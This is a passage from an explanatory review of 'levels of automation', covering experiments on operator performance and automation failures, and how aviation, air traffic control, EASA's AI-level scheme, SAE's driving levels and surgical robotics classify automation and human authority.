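| **Both generate options** | Shared control (4) | Decision support (5) |

Another four levels assign generating options and selecting one as separate tasks, and the computer always implements the choice. Level 8 differs from level 9 only in that the person still helps to generate the options.

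| | Person selects | Computer selects |
|---|---|---|
| **Both generate options** | Decision support (5) | Automated decision making (8) |
| **Computer generates options** | Rigid system (7) | Supervisory control (9) |

In the task Kaber and Endsley describe, the thirty students removed coloured boxes that drifted at different speeds towards the centre of a screen. They gained points for each box they removed and lost points for each one that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to remove them all, so the students needed a strategy.

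Students dealt with more boxes at levels 2 and 3 than at levels 4 and 5, so sharing the generation of options reduced their output regardless of how the options were implemented. Who selected the option made little difference. For example, performance did not differ significantly between the rigid system and supervisory control.

Output was lower under automated decision making than under batch processing, probably because the student and the computer shared the job of generating options. An experimenter who had compared only these two levels might well have blamed the computer's takeover of selecting instead. The number of boxes that students let reach the centre was highest under manual control and lowest at levels 7 and 8, so more automation looked better on that measure.

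### What people see

Some researchers treat a change of display as a change in the level of automation. In *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, Qing, Liu and colleagues compared paper, electronic and computer-based procedures for nuclear operators and called them three levels of automation. Moving a procedure from paper to a screen changes how operators read it and keep their place, even if the computer takes over none of their work.

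Hall (2023) compared three types of computer-based procedure, the simplest of which is close to a paper procedure shown on a screen. Some of the performance benefits appeared with procedures that included plant indicators but no controls. Under the four-stage model, putting a reading next to the step that requires it is a modest form of automated information acquisition. A researcher who tested only the simplest procedure and one with both indicators and controls might credit the controls with a benefit that came from the indicators.

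The direction of this bias depends on whether the more automated version shows more information or less. If it shows more, it will look better in routine work, and perhaps after a failure too if the extra information stays on the screen. If it shows less, as when a single recommendation replaces a list of options, people have less to check its output against, and its failures will look worse.

In the robotic-arm experiment from Wickens's talk, replacing manual steering with an orange guide line mostly changed what people saw, since they still moved the arm themselves. When the autopilot replaced the guide line, it moved the arm for them. Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested 36 people on a similar simulated arm, with automation that recommended camera views or controlled the arm's path. Automation at later stages improved performance and lowered workload while it was reliable, but caused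 serious problems when it failed.

Li and colleagues therefore prefer a medium stage, which is sensible advice for a designer choosing between those systems. But if the medium version is a guide line, it may do well because the line shows people where the arm should go. A medium-stage system that shows them nothing new might not have the same advantage.

Even levels within one stage can differ in the kind of information they give the operator. In their grid for NASA, Sebok and colleagues put highlighting possible collisions at an intermediate level of information acquisition, and highlighting the camera view rated most valuable at the high level. Testing these two levels as they stand would compare a hazard warning with advice about where to look, and the warning might help more simply because collisions matter most.

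### Wrong advice and wrong information

Sarter and Schroeder compared information with recommendations in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which they encountered ice. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing problem, and nine had a command display that showed what to do about it. The experimenters also varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

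Either display helped the pilots when its information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate they did worse than pilots with no aid. The harm was particularly large with command displays and in unfamiliar conditions.

A command display can do more harm than a status display even when both are wrong equally often. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane can both make an aircraft stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite. A pilot who follows a wrong command may therefore make the stall worse, while one who gets a wrong status report still has to recall the right procedure and so has a moment to notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as reported.

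Suppose a status display and a command display are each wrong on ten of every hundred approaches. If pilots catch four of the wrong status reports but only two of the wrong commands, they will mishandle six approaches with the status display and eight with the command display.

This makes a higher degree of automation look worse after a failure. Whether that is a bias depends on the claim. An airline choosing a display should certainly count the extra harm. But supporters of the lumberjack effect also claim that more automation makes people lose track of what is happening. The extra harm is weak evidence for that, because a fully attentive pilot might still have followed a wrong command if there was no time to think.

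Setting the same reliability for both displays biases the comparison in the other direction. A recommendation usually depends on a diagnosis, so it can go wrong in more ways. If a system diagnoses the ice correctly 90% of the time and picks the right response to a correct diagnosis 95% of the time, it gets both right only 85.5% of the time. An experiment that makes the diagnosis and the recommendation equally reliable will therefore understate how often a real recommending system fails.

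### Practice and pace

More automation usually means less practice. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, students with the highlighting tool could resolve up to thirty conflicts themselves, while those with the resolving tool could resolve at most the six that the tool missed. They were slower on those, and inexperience may explain some of the delay.

This bias makes a higher degree of automation look worse after a failure, at least for students. They never had the chance to learn the job, whereas a controller with ten years' experience won't forget in one afternoon how to separate aircraft. The laboratory result could therefore overstate the short-term problem for professionals and miss the skill they lose gradually over years of using the tool.

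Experimenters can vary the amount of manual work separately from the level of automation. In Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, thirty people worked at five of the ten levels, with different schedules for switching between automation and manual control. According to a later summary by Kaber and colleagues, low to intermediate automation gave better situation awareness and performance than either manual control or full automation, and longer automated periods reduced workload. Comparing workload at two levels could therefore be misleading if the automation was on for longer at one of them.

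Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, developed this combination of levels and schedules.

The level of automation can also change how far ahead people work. In the experiment with the coloured boxes, students at some levels dealt with one box at a time, while in batch processing and automated decision making they lined up several for the computer to process. After a failure, students who had been lining up boxes took longer to recover and dealt with fewer boxes. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to the students thinking about future boxes and neglecting the present state of the system.

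The two levels are 3 and 8 on a ten-level scale, so the degree of automation poorly explains this result. Testing only levels 2 and 3 would have produced what looked like the lumberjack effect, while testing only levels 8 and 9 might have produced the reverse.

The machine may also set the pace. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, had students carry out an emergency procedure under two arrangements: management by consent, where the automation acted when the student told it to, and management by exception, where it went ahead mostly by itself but the student could intervene.

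The ratings in the table run from 0 to 100, and a higher number means a heavier load. The reaction times are from a second task the students did alongside the procedure.

| Measure | By consent | By exception | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 22.2 | 25.4 | No |
| Time pressure | 19.1 | 28.1 | Yes |
| Reaction time on second task | 12.5 seconds | 10.1 seconds | Yes |

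The more automated version made students feel more hurried, yet they responded faster on the second task. They probably had more time for other things because they no longer had to approve each step, but felt hurried because they had to keep up with a procedure that didn't wait for their approval. This time pressure could hide the fall in workload that the lumberjack effect predicts. It could also make failures look worse, because people who are trying to keep up have less time to check. Slowing the more automated version to the speed of the other one would show how much the pace matters.

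*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* also compares the consent version with an earlier experiment in which students ran a similar procedure without automation. Overall workload was 30.9 in the earlier experiment and 22.5 with the automation. But the earlier students worked in crews of three and the later ones worked alone, and the order of the steps also differed. The rated demand of listening to and understanding speech dropped from 69.9 to 10.2, probably because a student working alone had nobody to listen to. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the lower workload was due to automation.

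### What counts as a failure

Experiments also differ in how the automation fails. In two of the four ten-minute trials in Endsley and Kaber's experiment, students lost the automation completely three times, for a minute each time. They had to take over the work, which mainly tests skill and knowledge of the current situation. The pilots with the faulty icing display instead had to discover the fault while the display kept giving information as usual. Someone who is good at taking over the work could still be bad at discovering a fault.

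Raising the degree of automation can change which failures are possible. Sebok and colleagues list several for a robotic arm. An alert can miss a hazard or warn of one that doesn't exist. A recommendation can be worse than what the operator is already doing. Automation that moves the arm can choose and follow the wrong path. An experimenter who compares an alert with an autopilot can't give both the same failure, so has to choose two failures that seem comparable.

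That choice can decide the result. If the autopilot fails by swinging the arm in an obviously wrong direction and the alert fails by staying silent, people will notice the autopilot's failure sooner, and more automation will look safer. More automation will look worse if the autopilot fails by drifting slightly off course and the alert fails by giving a false alarm that the operator can dismiss at a glance.

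In some of Li and colleagues' scenarios, the automation that controlled the arm's path failed, and in others the automation that helped to avoid hazards failed. Only the path-control failures clearly meet Wickens and colleagues' condition that the automation whose degree varies must itself fail. The hazard-avoidance failures are still informative for NASA, since an astronaut with an autopilot may stop looking out for hazards. But they test whether people keep watching their surroundings, not whether they can take over the steering.

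The number of failures also matters, because people who have seen a tool fail several times will watch it more closely, which should reduce the harm from relying on it. This may help to explain why the two recent air traffic experiments disagree. The tools in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment missed six conflicts each, so students with the highlighting tool had several chances to learn to look beyond the highlights. In the experiment with 192 people, the automation failed once, and people overlooked the failure most often when they were using the highlighting tool. The experiments differ in other ways, so this is only a guess, but researchers could test it by separately analysing the first conflict that each person's tool missed.

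### An experiment that would separate them

Air traffic control would be a convenient setting for an experiment, because the work divides into finding conflicts between aircraft and resolving them. Help with finding could have three levels: none, a list of three suspicious pairs of aircraft, or only the pair most likely to conflict. Help with resolving could also have three: none, three possible solutions, or one. Combining these levels gives nine versions of the tool, including some that designers seldom build, such as one that helps resolve conflicts but not find them.

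A suggested solution would normally reveal that there is a conflict, so the tool should offer solutions only after the controller has clicked on a pair of aircraft.

Half the people using each version would also have a side view of the traffic that shows differences in altitude, making 18 groups. With 14 people per group, as in Manzey and colleagues' experiment, the total would be 252, not many more than the 204 students Griffiths and colleagues tested. Each level of help with resolving would have 84 people, enough to detect fairly modest differences between the levels. Differences that appear only in particular combinations would be harder to detect.

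The possible explanations predict different patterns when the tool fails.

| What matters | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Latest stage | People with help resolving do worse, whether or not they also have help finding |
| Number of stages | People with both kinds of help do worse than people with either kind alone |
| Level | People shown one pair or one solution do worse than people shown three |
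| Displayed information | The differences shrink among people with the side view |

Several other things would have to stay the same. Everyone should resolve the same number of conflicts by hand before the failure, with the tool switched off for some of them if necessary. The failure should involve the same two aircraft at the same moment. Each person could experience both a tool that stops working and one that gives a wrong answer. Half would experience them in each order, and whichever failure came first would also be analysed separately. If the controller accepts a wrong answer, the consequence should be the same whether the answer was about which aircraft are in conflict or how to separate them.

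Matching the steps is harder. One step of help with finding may save far more work than one step of help with resolving, and the experimenters would then mistake an effect of the amount of help for an effect of the stage. They could measure in advance how many seconds each aid saves and adjust the aids until the savings are similar. This would remove the most obvious imbalance from this one comparison, though it wouldn't produce a general scale of automation.

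Several experiments contain parts of this design. Crocoll and Coury varied the stage and included a group with both kinds of help. Endsley and Kaber's ten levels include the two sets of clean comparisons, though thirty students were few for that many levels. The side-view study in Wickens's talk changed the displayed information but kept the degree of automation the same. The experiment with 192 people combined two tools and varied which one failed.

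*The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* comes closer to crossing stage with level. Forty novices did an air traffic control task and a second task with automated help at different stages. The computer either suggested turning the help on or off, or switched it without asking. The researchers expected compulsory switching to work better for analysis and decisions, because considering a suggestion would add to already demanding mental work. But the experiment varied the computer's authority over when to help, not how much help it gave once the automation was on.

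None of these experiments varies stage, level and displayed information independently. Testing them one at a time would take less work but could miss an effect that depends on a combination. Kaber and colleagues cite a 1995 air traffic simulation by Laois and Giannacourou in which automating decisions reduced performance, particularly when the level of automation was high. If that pattern is general, the harm from a high level depends on the stage, and researchers who varied the level only for automation that helps find conflicts might wrongly conclude that level hardly matters.

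## Assigning levels to aircraft, cars, control rooms and surgical robots

Experimenters can build a tool at whatever level they want to test, but airlines, regulators and carmakers have to assign a level to equipment that already exists or that somebody else is designing. Some practitioners have tried and given up, while others have kept the same levels for years.

### Airliners

Airlines are the best-documented case of giving up on strictly defined levels of automation. *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a joint group of the US Federal Aviation Administration and the aviation industry, examined how crews use automation to control an aircraft's path. It found that levels did not fit a simple hierarchy, a finding that Jamieson and Skraaning quote. The finding came from the experience of several airlines that had started with strict definitions of levels and dropped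 them after using them in training and in flight.

Airlines also differed over which level pilots should use. Some required the highest level possible in the circumstances, while others let pilots use whichever level they thought appropriate. Even airlines that flew the same type of aircraft and had the same guidance from its manufacturer had markedly different policies.

Pilots combine features that have different functions. The autopilot moves the flight controls, and the autothrust sets the engine power. The flight director is a display that shows the pilot how to pitch and bank. All three need targets, which can come from the route stored in the flight management system or from a heading, altitude and speed the pilot dials in.

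Suppose an airline defines four levels:

- Level 1: everything is off
- Level 2: the pilot steers by hand with the flight director and sets the power
- Level 3: the autopilot and autothrust fly to targets that the pilot dials in
- Level 4: the autopilot and autothrust follow the stored route

During an approach, a pilot switches off the autopilot to steer by hand, but leaves the autothrust on and keeps the flight director on the stored route. No single level on the airline's scale fits this combination, because steering by hand belongs to Level 2, automatic power to Level 3 and the stored route to Level 4. The 2000 version of the ten-level scale fits it no better, as the table shows.

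| Function | Who does it | Nearest of the ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing pitch and bank | The flight director suggests, the pilot decides | 4 |
| Moving the flight controls | The pilot | 1 |
| Choosing and setting engine power | The autothrust, with the result visible on the instruments | 7 or 8 |

When a pilot steers by hand with the autothrust on, and raises the nose so that the aircraft slows down, the autothrust adds power to hold the speed. The pilot needs to remember this, because it would not happen in ordinary manual flight. Calling the arrangement "Level 2" because the pilot is steering would leave out this difference.

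If pilots could set the autopilot, autothrust, flight director and source of targets independently, there would be 16 combinations. The airline's levels describe four of them. Some of the other 12 may be useless or impossible, but steering by hand with autothrust on is normal in some aircraft.

Some airlines told pilots who were confused about the automation to turn all of it off. The Flight Deck Automation Working Group thought this might be too simple, because in some aircraft it could be better to disengage the autopilot and leave the autothrust on. A strict hierarchy, in which a pilot can only move up or down, doesn't include that combination.

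The airlines that dropped their definitions now let pilots choose a suitable combination of features. *Safety and Automation in Aviation*, a set of slides on the lessons of cockpit automation, recommends a policy for managing the flight path instead of a policy for automation. It still describes levels as useful for communicating ideas but hard to put into practice. One airline in the working group's study could specify the task and the display without using a level. It had pilots fly precision approaches by hand, using a head-up display, instead of letting the aircraft land itself, and found that they were more engaged and better prepared to abandon a landing and climb away.

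The finding about levels comes mainly from interviews, with no detail more precise than "several airlines". David Woods, a critic of levels, was a member of the group, but so were many people from manufacturers, airlines and the regulator. The problem they describe is also easy to reproduce with any airliner's controls.

### Air traffic control tools

Giving each function its own level avoids part of this problem. Luca Save and Beatrice Feuerberg published such a taxonomy in 2012, which they had worked on for SESAR, the European programme to modernize air traffic management. They started from the four stages of the 2000 model, which had detailed levels only for decisions. *Not all or nothing, not all the same* (Save, 2014) describes the result as a table with a column for each stage. Including the manual level at the bottom of each column, the table has six levels for acquiring information,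 six for analysing it, seven for decisions and nine for actions.

The taxonomy came partly from theory and partly from 26 examples of automation in aircraft and control centres. One example was an Airbus function that connects the autopilot to the collision avoidance system, which tells each pilot to climb or descend when two aircraft get dangerously close. Pilots normally disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre themselves, but with the Airbus function the autopilot flies it.

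Save's team put the decision at level C4, "low-level automatic decision making", in both cases because the system chooses the manoeuvre. The action's level rose from D2, step-by-step support, to D6, medium-level automation. It did not reach D8, full automation, because the crew still have to monitor the manoeuvre and can disconnect the autopilot.

This improves on the ten-level scale, which mixes the decision with the action from level 5 up. The rating also corrects the mistaken belief, which Save had encountered, that the new function took the pilot out of the loop.

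The team also compared conflict detectors that check only when the controller asks, for example before giving an instruction, with ones that raise an alert by themselves. Both analyse information, but the automatic alert has the higher level. Automatic alerts were more helpful in simple airspace. Where many aircraft were climbing and descending, the software predicted their paths less accurately and raised too many false alarms, so checking on request was better.

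Another comparison involved a tool for sequencing arriving aircraft. One version showed rough advice, such as "LL" for an aircraft that had to lose six minutes or more. A more automated version showed an exact speed and the time to start descending. That should have produced a more orderly queue, but terrain and local airspace restrictions often made the exact advice impractical. The controllers preferred "LL" because it let them choose between slowing the aircraft and bringing it down early, whereas they could only follow or ignore the exact advice.

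These cases show that the levels can describe real differences between tools. They are a weak test of whether the taxonomy fits new systems, because the team used its examples to develop the levels. The comparisons also give no reason to prefer a higher level, and the right choice depended on the airspace each time.

European planners still use levels for the system as a whole. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap* sets a target of level 2 for European air traffic management by 2035 and level 4 for certain phases of flight by 2045, with lower levels where necessary. The Defense Science Board had criticized a similar practice, treating each level as the next milestone. A control centre could reach the target by installing a tool that gives exact arrival advice, even if its controllers ignored the advice.

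### Aviation's levels for AI

A regulator needs a single answer more than a controller does, because it must decide how much evidence to demand before approving a system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed levels for systems that use AI. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) describes four levels, numbered 0 to 3. The agency's detailed guidance of March 2024 has no Level 0 and divides each of the others in two. The table combines the two versions.

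| Level | What the AI-based system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Automated analysis in the background |
| 1A | Helps a person gather or analyse information | Sorting incoming information or making a prediction |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A | Carries out decisions under a person's full oversight | Setting up the aircraft for an approach |
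| 2B | Shares decisions and tasks with a person, and reallocates them during the work | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person who steps in when alerted | A fleet of drones with one supervisor |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | Unsupervised operation |

In its 2024 guidance, EASA gives a system with several functions the highest level that any of them reaches. Suppose a controller's tool uses machine learning to highlight conflicts (1A), suggest solutions (1B) and, if the controller switches on this function, send instructions that the controller can override (2A). The tool is at Level 2A even if most controllers never switch on the last function.

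This AI level stays the same throughout the system's use. EASA contrasts it with a level of automation, which can change from one phase of a flight to the next. The fixed level can't describe what the controller is doing at a given moment, but the regulator instead needs to know the most that the system could do, so that the developer provides evidence for that capability.

Like the degree of automation, this order can rank a minor aid above a more consequential one at an earlier stage. Software that hides aircraft from a controller would be Level 1A and software that suggests a radio frequency is Level 1B, although hiding the wrong aircraft could be much more dangerous than suggesting the wrong frequency. EASA deals with this by also rating how critical a system is to safety. Both ratings affect which requirements apply, and the 2024 guidance initially keeps machine learning out of the most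 critical components whatever their AI level.

The boundary between Levels 1 and 2A is unclear. If a pilot makes a decision and the software carries it out, the guidance puts the software at Level 2A. But under a note in the same passage, Level 1 software may also act automatically, and this doesn't affect its classification. A developer could use the note to argue for Level 1, but another rule requires applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt.

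In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of its guidance that would extend the scheme to Level 3, and took comments until 12 August. The agency had also proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025.

### Cars

SAE J3016, the standard behind the six levels for cars, classifies driving automation features. FAME's *SAE taxonomy of driving automation* (2025), a European glossary entry on the 2021 edition, explains that the roles of the user and the system can be used to sort features because the user's role changes when a feature does more. The table paraphrases definitions from the 2018 edition, as quoted in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems* (Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2019).

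| Level | What the feature does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches for hazards and supervises |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Takes over on request or after some failures |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions and copes with its own failures | Need not respond to a request |
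| 5 | As Level 4, in all conditions | Need not respond to a request |

According to FAME's *Level 4* (2025), the 2021 edition no longer mentions a request at that level and refers instead to a user who will not "need to intervene".

A car can have features at several levels. On one journey, a driver might use adaptive cruise control (Level 1), add automatic steering on the motorway (Level 2), and then let a traffic-jam feature do all the driving at low speed (Level 3). "A Level 3 car" is shorthand for a car with at least one Level 3 feature, but its driver may have to watch the road for most of the journey.

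Automatic emergency braking doesn't count towards any of these levels, because Levels 1 to 5 require a feature to drive in a sustained way and emergency braking acts only for a moment. FAME's *Level 0* (2025) confirms that a driver with active safety systems is still at Level 0. One Level 0 car can therefore brake automatically for a child who runs into the road while another does not. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the 2016 edition also left out some lane-keeping assistance, and wonder how useful such a scheme can be for design and regulation.

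Excluding emergency braking from the levels makes sense if their purpose is to describe the driver's role, since the driver must still drive as if it weren't there. The exclusion also makes the level a poor guide to how much safety equipment a car has.

Manufacturers also strongly influence the level a feature receives. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, cite a clause under which levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the manufacturer's design intent. They also report that many American states allowed features up to Level 2 without formal regulation. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to describe a very capable feature as Level 2 and make the driver responsible for supervising it.

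Canellas and Haga argue that the Level 2 label hides how hard it is for a driver to supervise the automation. The driver has to take over immediately when necessary, but often can't tell when that is. All five fatal Tesla crashes they discuss involved Level 2. The standard states that it sets no requirements, so it can't be the whole cause of a bad design. But a regulator that uses the levels to decide which cars to examine needs more than the standard's definitions.

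A car's automation level does not fully determine what the driver still has to do. Heikoop and colleagues listed 128 skills that a newly qualified European driver needs. They estimated that between 114 and 127 of these remained necessary at Level 1, depending on the feature, and 114 at Level 2. The number of unfamiliar situations a driver had to be able to reason through rose from 65 with no automation to 81 at Level 2. The counts treat every skill as equal and rest partly on the researchers' own inferences, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, they suggest that automation can require drivers to understand more even when it gives them less to do.

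### Drilling rigs, control rooms and operating theatres

Drilling engineers found levels even less useful than the airlines did. In September 2014 Clinton Chapman, a chief software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, spoke at a workshop on automating drilling. A technical group of the Society of Petroleum Engineers had been reviewing the scales of Sheridan and Verplank and of Endsley and Kaber over five or six meetings. Chapman asked whether anyone in the room found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. When Greg Jamieson asked for confirmation, Chapman said that levels were an abstraction and not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

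Jamieson and Skraaning, who tell this story, are critics of levels. Their account covers one session, in which people may have stayed silent for other reasons, and doesn't include the engineers' detailed objections. Still, the group had spent several meetings on the idea, so they didn't dismiss it casually.

One possible objection comes from control rooms, where several automatic devices can act on the same equipment. Suppose a controller continuously adjusts the flow through a pump, a start-up program asks the operator to approve each step, and a protection system stops the pump if it overheats. On the ten-level scale, the start-up program is at level 5 and the protection system at about level 7. Each rating is reasonable, but the pump as a whole has no level. The ratings also don't cover what happens when the protection system stops a pump that the program is trying to start, which is what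 an engineer most needs to get right.

A surgical robot's rating depends heavily on how much of the operation is counted as the task. Suppose a robot drills a hole in a bone for a screw. The surgeon has chosen the position on a scan and approved the path, and can stop the drill at any time. The drilling itself is highly automated, because the robot controls the angle and depth from start to finish. The operation as a whole is less automated, since the robot does one short part and the surgeon makes the diagnosis, plans the repair, and opens and closes the wound.

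Both ratings are accurate, but a hospital that compares this robot with another needs to rate both robots on the same task. For aircraft, EASA tells applicants to rate the main task that the person and the system do together, because splitting a system into small functions could give it too high a level.

Other surgical robots copy the movements of the surgeon's hands. They are at level 1 of the 1978 version, like an undersea arm that an operator steers with a master control. A robot that also filters out hand tremor doesn't fit level 1 of the 2000 version, because it gives the surgeon some help.

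### Whether two raters would agree

A level is of little use to a regulator or buyer if it depends on who assigns it. Experts have rated similar devices differently. Parasuraman and colleagues treated the ground-proximity warning to pull up as a suggestion, level 4 out of ten. Save classed the collision avoidance system's instruction to climb or descend as an automatic decision. If machine learning produced that instruction, it would be Level 1B (assistance) under EASA's scheme, as long as the pilot flew the manoeuvre.

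These are three different scales, so the numbers needn't match. But the ratings also reflect different judgements about whether an order the pilot can physically disobey is advice or a decision, and two people using the same scale could easily disagree about that.

Heikoop and colleagues discussed automatic emergency braking under Levels 1 and 2 of the standard, which puts a car with only this feature at Level 0. They counted the feature as taking over one of the driver's 128 skills, which appears to be why their range for Level 1 goes as high as 127. If researchers who quote the definitions in full can place a common feature differently, a buyer or a journalist probably will too.

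Raters can agree often just because they put most items in the same category, so a measure of agreement should account for chance. Suppose two surgeons independently rate 100 surgical robots, and each puts 90 at level 1 and ten at level 2. If they had assigned these ratings at random, they would still be expected to agree on 82 robots, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they agree on 88, that is six more than expected by chance, out of a possible 18. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is then 6/18, or 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

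A good test would therefore include many cases that are hard to classify, such as emergency braking or software that carries out a pilot's decision. It would also separate disagreement about the scale from disagreement about what the machine does. Raters who have only a sales brochure may differ because they don't know whether the software waits for approval, and a better scale wouldn't resolve that.

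### What the lasting schemes have in common

SAE has kept its levels through at least three editions, and EASA has added detail while keeping the same basic progression from assistance to advanced automation. Both schemes classify a design, which an engineer can examine before anyone uses it. Both have few main levels and include rules for awkward cases. SAE excludes momentary interventions, and EASA assigns the highest level that applies. Save and Feuerberg's taxonomy has many more levels, but it also rates a particular function of a specific tool.

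The airlines wanted levels to guide pilots during a flight, and the drilling engineers wanted them to help with design. Both needed to know how features combine, which a level doesn't show. A coarse category is enough for a regulator sorting applications, because the regulator will ask for the details later.

Neither SAE nor EASA relies on the level alone to predict how well people will perform, so the continued use of their schemes is not evidence that levels can predict performance. Schemes also last because institutions have built on them. Once a road safety agency, state governments and manufacturers all use the same six levels, replacing them would be expensive even if somebody devised a better set.

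## Level of automation, authority, autonomy and responsibility

When a carmaker classes a feature as Level 2, it describes what the car does and also makes the driver responsible for supervising it. The single number then stands for four different things: the level of automation (how much of the work the machine does), authority (who may make or override a decision), autonomy (how far the system can pursue a goal without outside direction) and responsibility (who answers for the result).

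### Changing one and keeping the rest

Level of automation, authority, autonomy and responsibility often rise and fall together, so people easily confuse them. But each can change without the others, as the invented pairs in the table show.

| What changes | First case | Second case | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | A tool lists every way to separate two aircraft | The tool suggests only one | The controller decides and answers for the result |
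| Authority | A tool sends an instruction once the controller approves it | The tool sends it once the controller's supervisor approves it | The tool does the same work, and the same employer answers for it |
| Autonomy | A system shuts a reactor down when a reading passes a fixed limit | A system keeps the reactor safe by whatever means it works out | Both act without asking, and the plant's owner answers for them |
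| Responsibility | The law makes the driver answer for a self-driving car's crash | The law makes the manufacturer answer for it | The car and its controls are identical |

The automatic reactor shutdown is near the top of the ten-level scale because it acts without human approval, but it has only one response to a few conditions. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, would call it automated rather than autonomous. They use "automated" for systems that follow clear, repeatable rules and "autonomous" for systems that deal with unstructured surroundings and may do things nobody predicted. A drone that plans its own search of a coastline but needs approval before entering each new area has more autonomy than the shutdown system but a lower level of automation.

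Authority covers both whether a system may act without permission and whether a person may ignore, change or override what it does. *A theoretical framework for designing human-centered automotive automation systems* (Muslim and Itoh, 2018) keeps these two parts separate. For example, a car that brakes by itself but stops braking if the driver presses the accelerator can act without permission, but the driver has the final say.

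Responsibility also has more than one meaning. Douer and Meyer distinguish *role responsibility*, the duties a person is accountable for, from *causal responsibility*, how much the person contributed to the outcome. Suppose a controller works with a level 4 adviser, which suggests one solution that she is free to reject. If she accepts every suggestion for a year, she keeps full authority and full role responsibility, but the adviser determines every instruction, as it would at level 7.

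### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

In 2012 Frank Flemisch and several colleagues, who worked on automated driving, proposed a framework for how authority, control and responsibility should fit together. They added *ability*, the skill, resources and time to perceive a situation, choose an action and carry it out. Authority is what a person or machine is allowed to do, and control is actual influence over events. Responsibility means both a duty assigned in advance and a later judgement about who was to blame.

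Ability makes control possible and authority permits it, but neither guarantees it. For example, a skilled driver isn't steering if her hands are in her lap. The framework's main rule is that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than either. A parent crossing a busy road with a small child follows this rule by deciding when to cross and taking responsibility for both of them.

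The group warned of several ways to break the rule, the most extreme being automation that does the whole task while the person keeps all the responsibility. People in that position can become what some researchers call "moral crumple zones", taking the blame when a system they barely controlled goes wrong.

Authority can also exceed ability. In HAVEit, a European research project, the test vehicles could brake automatically in an emergency if the driver responded too slowly. The driver could still override the braking, despite no longer being able to deal with the situation. The designers knew this was inconsistent but accepted it because the law required that drivers always be able to override such interventions.

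Another danger is confusion over who is in control. Nobody steers if the driver thinks the car is steering while the car's software registers the driver as steering. If both try to control the car, they work against each other. The HAVEit vehicles therefore gave up control only after a clear sign that the driver had taken it, such as force on the steering wheel or a pedal. Otherwise, the vehicle brought itself to a safe stop.

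The framework works well as a checklist, but it is hard to compare how much ability someone has with how much authority they have. Flemisch's group drew both on a line from full human control to full machine control, and treated the level of automation as the machine's share. A right of veto is difficult to place on that line. A driver who could stop a manoeuvre but lets it continue has authority over it, but it isn't obvious what percentage of the control she has.

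### Who may switch the automation

Authority to control a task is different from authority to change who controls it. Researchers call the second kind *invocation authority* when it concerns switching automation on, off or to another level. The person or the computer may hold it, or one may propose a change and the other accept. Cruise control does the same work whether the driver or the car switched it on, so the level of automation doesn't determine who has invocation authority.

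In HAVEit, the driver could choose between three modes, and the vehicle could usually only suggest a change. It could raise the level of automation by itself for emergency braking, or if the driver ignored repeated requests to take over. It could also start handing control back when it was about to reach its limits or detected that the driver was drowsy or distracted. Handing control to a drowsy driver fits badly with the rule about ability. The group explained this choice by appealing to responsibility, which shows that parts of the framework can conflict.

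Some evidence suggests that people perform better when they can decide whether automation switches on. In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, the experiment that compared suggested with compulsory switching, people performed significantly better while the automation was on if the computer had suggested it rather than imposed it. The expected drawback of suggestions for analysis and decisions did not appear. The comparison may be biased because people could turn down a suggestion, so the automated periods may have been the ones in which they most wanted help.

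### Automation and human control as two axes

Shneiderman argued in 2020 that the ten levels wrongly imply that more automation must mean less human control. He proposed measuring the two separately, which gives four combinations of high and low.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | A surgical robot that makes the surgeon's cuts more precise |
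| Low human control | A clock, a mousetrap, a land mine | An airbag, anti-lock brakes, a pacemaker |

Shneiderman thinks designers should often aim for both high automation and high human control, especially for complex and poorly understood tasks. For example, a camera can set the focus and exposure while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment.

Both can be high here because the person and the machine control different things. But a photographer who wants a blurred background loses some control if only the camera can set the aperture. This leaves open whether both can still be high when the person and the machine would make different choices about the same thing.

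Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, analyse a case of this kind. The car in front brakes sharply and the driver behind does nothing. The computer can warn the driver or apply the brakes itself. Either way, it must recognize the danger and notice that the driver isn't braking, but the warning works only if the driver also responds in time:

- P(automatic braking prevents the accident) = P(computer recognizes the danger) × P(computer notices that the driver isn't braking)
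- P(warning prevents the accident) = the same product × P(driver responds in time)

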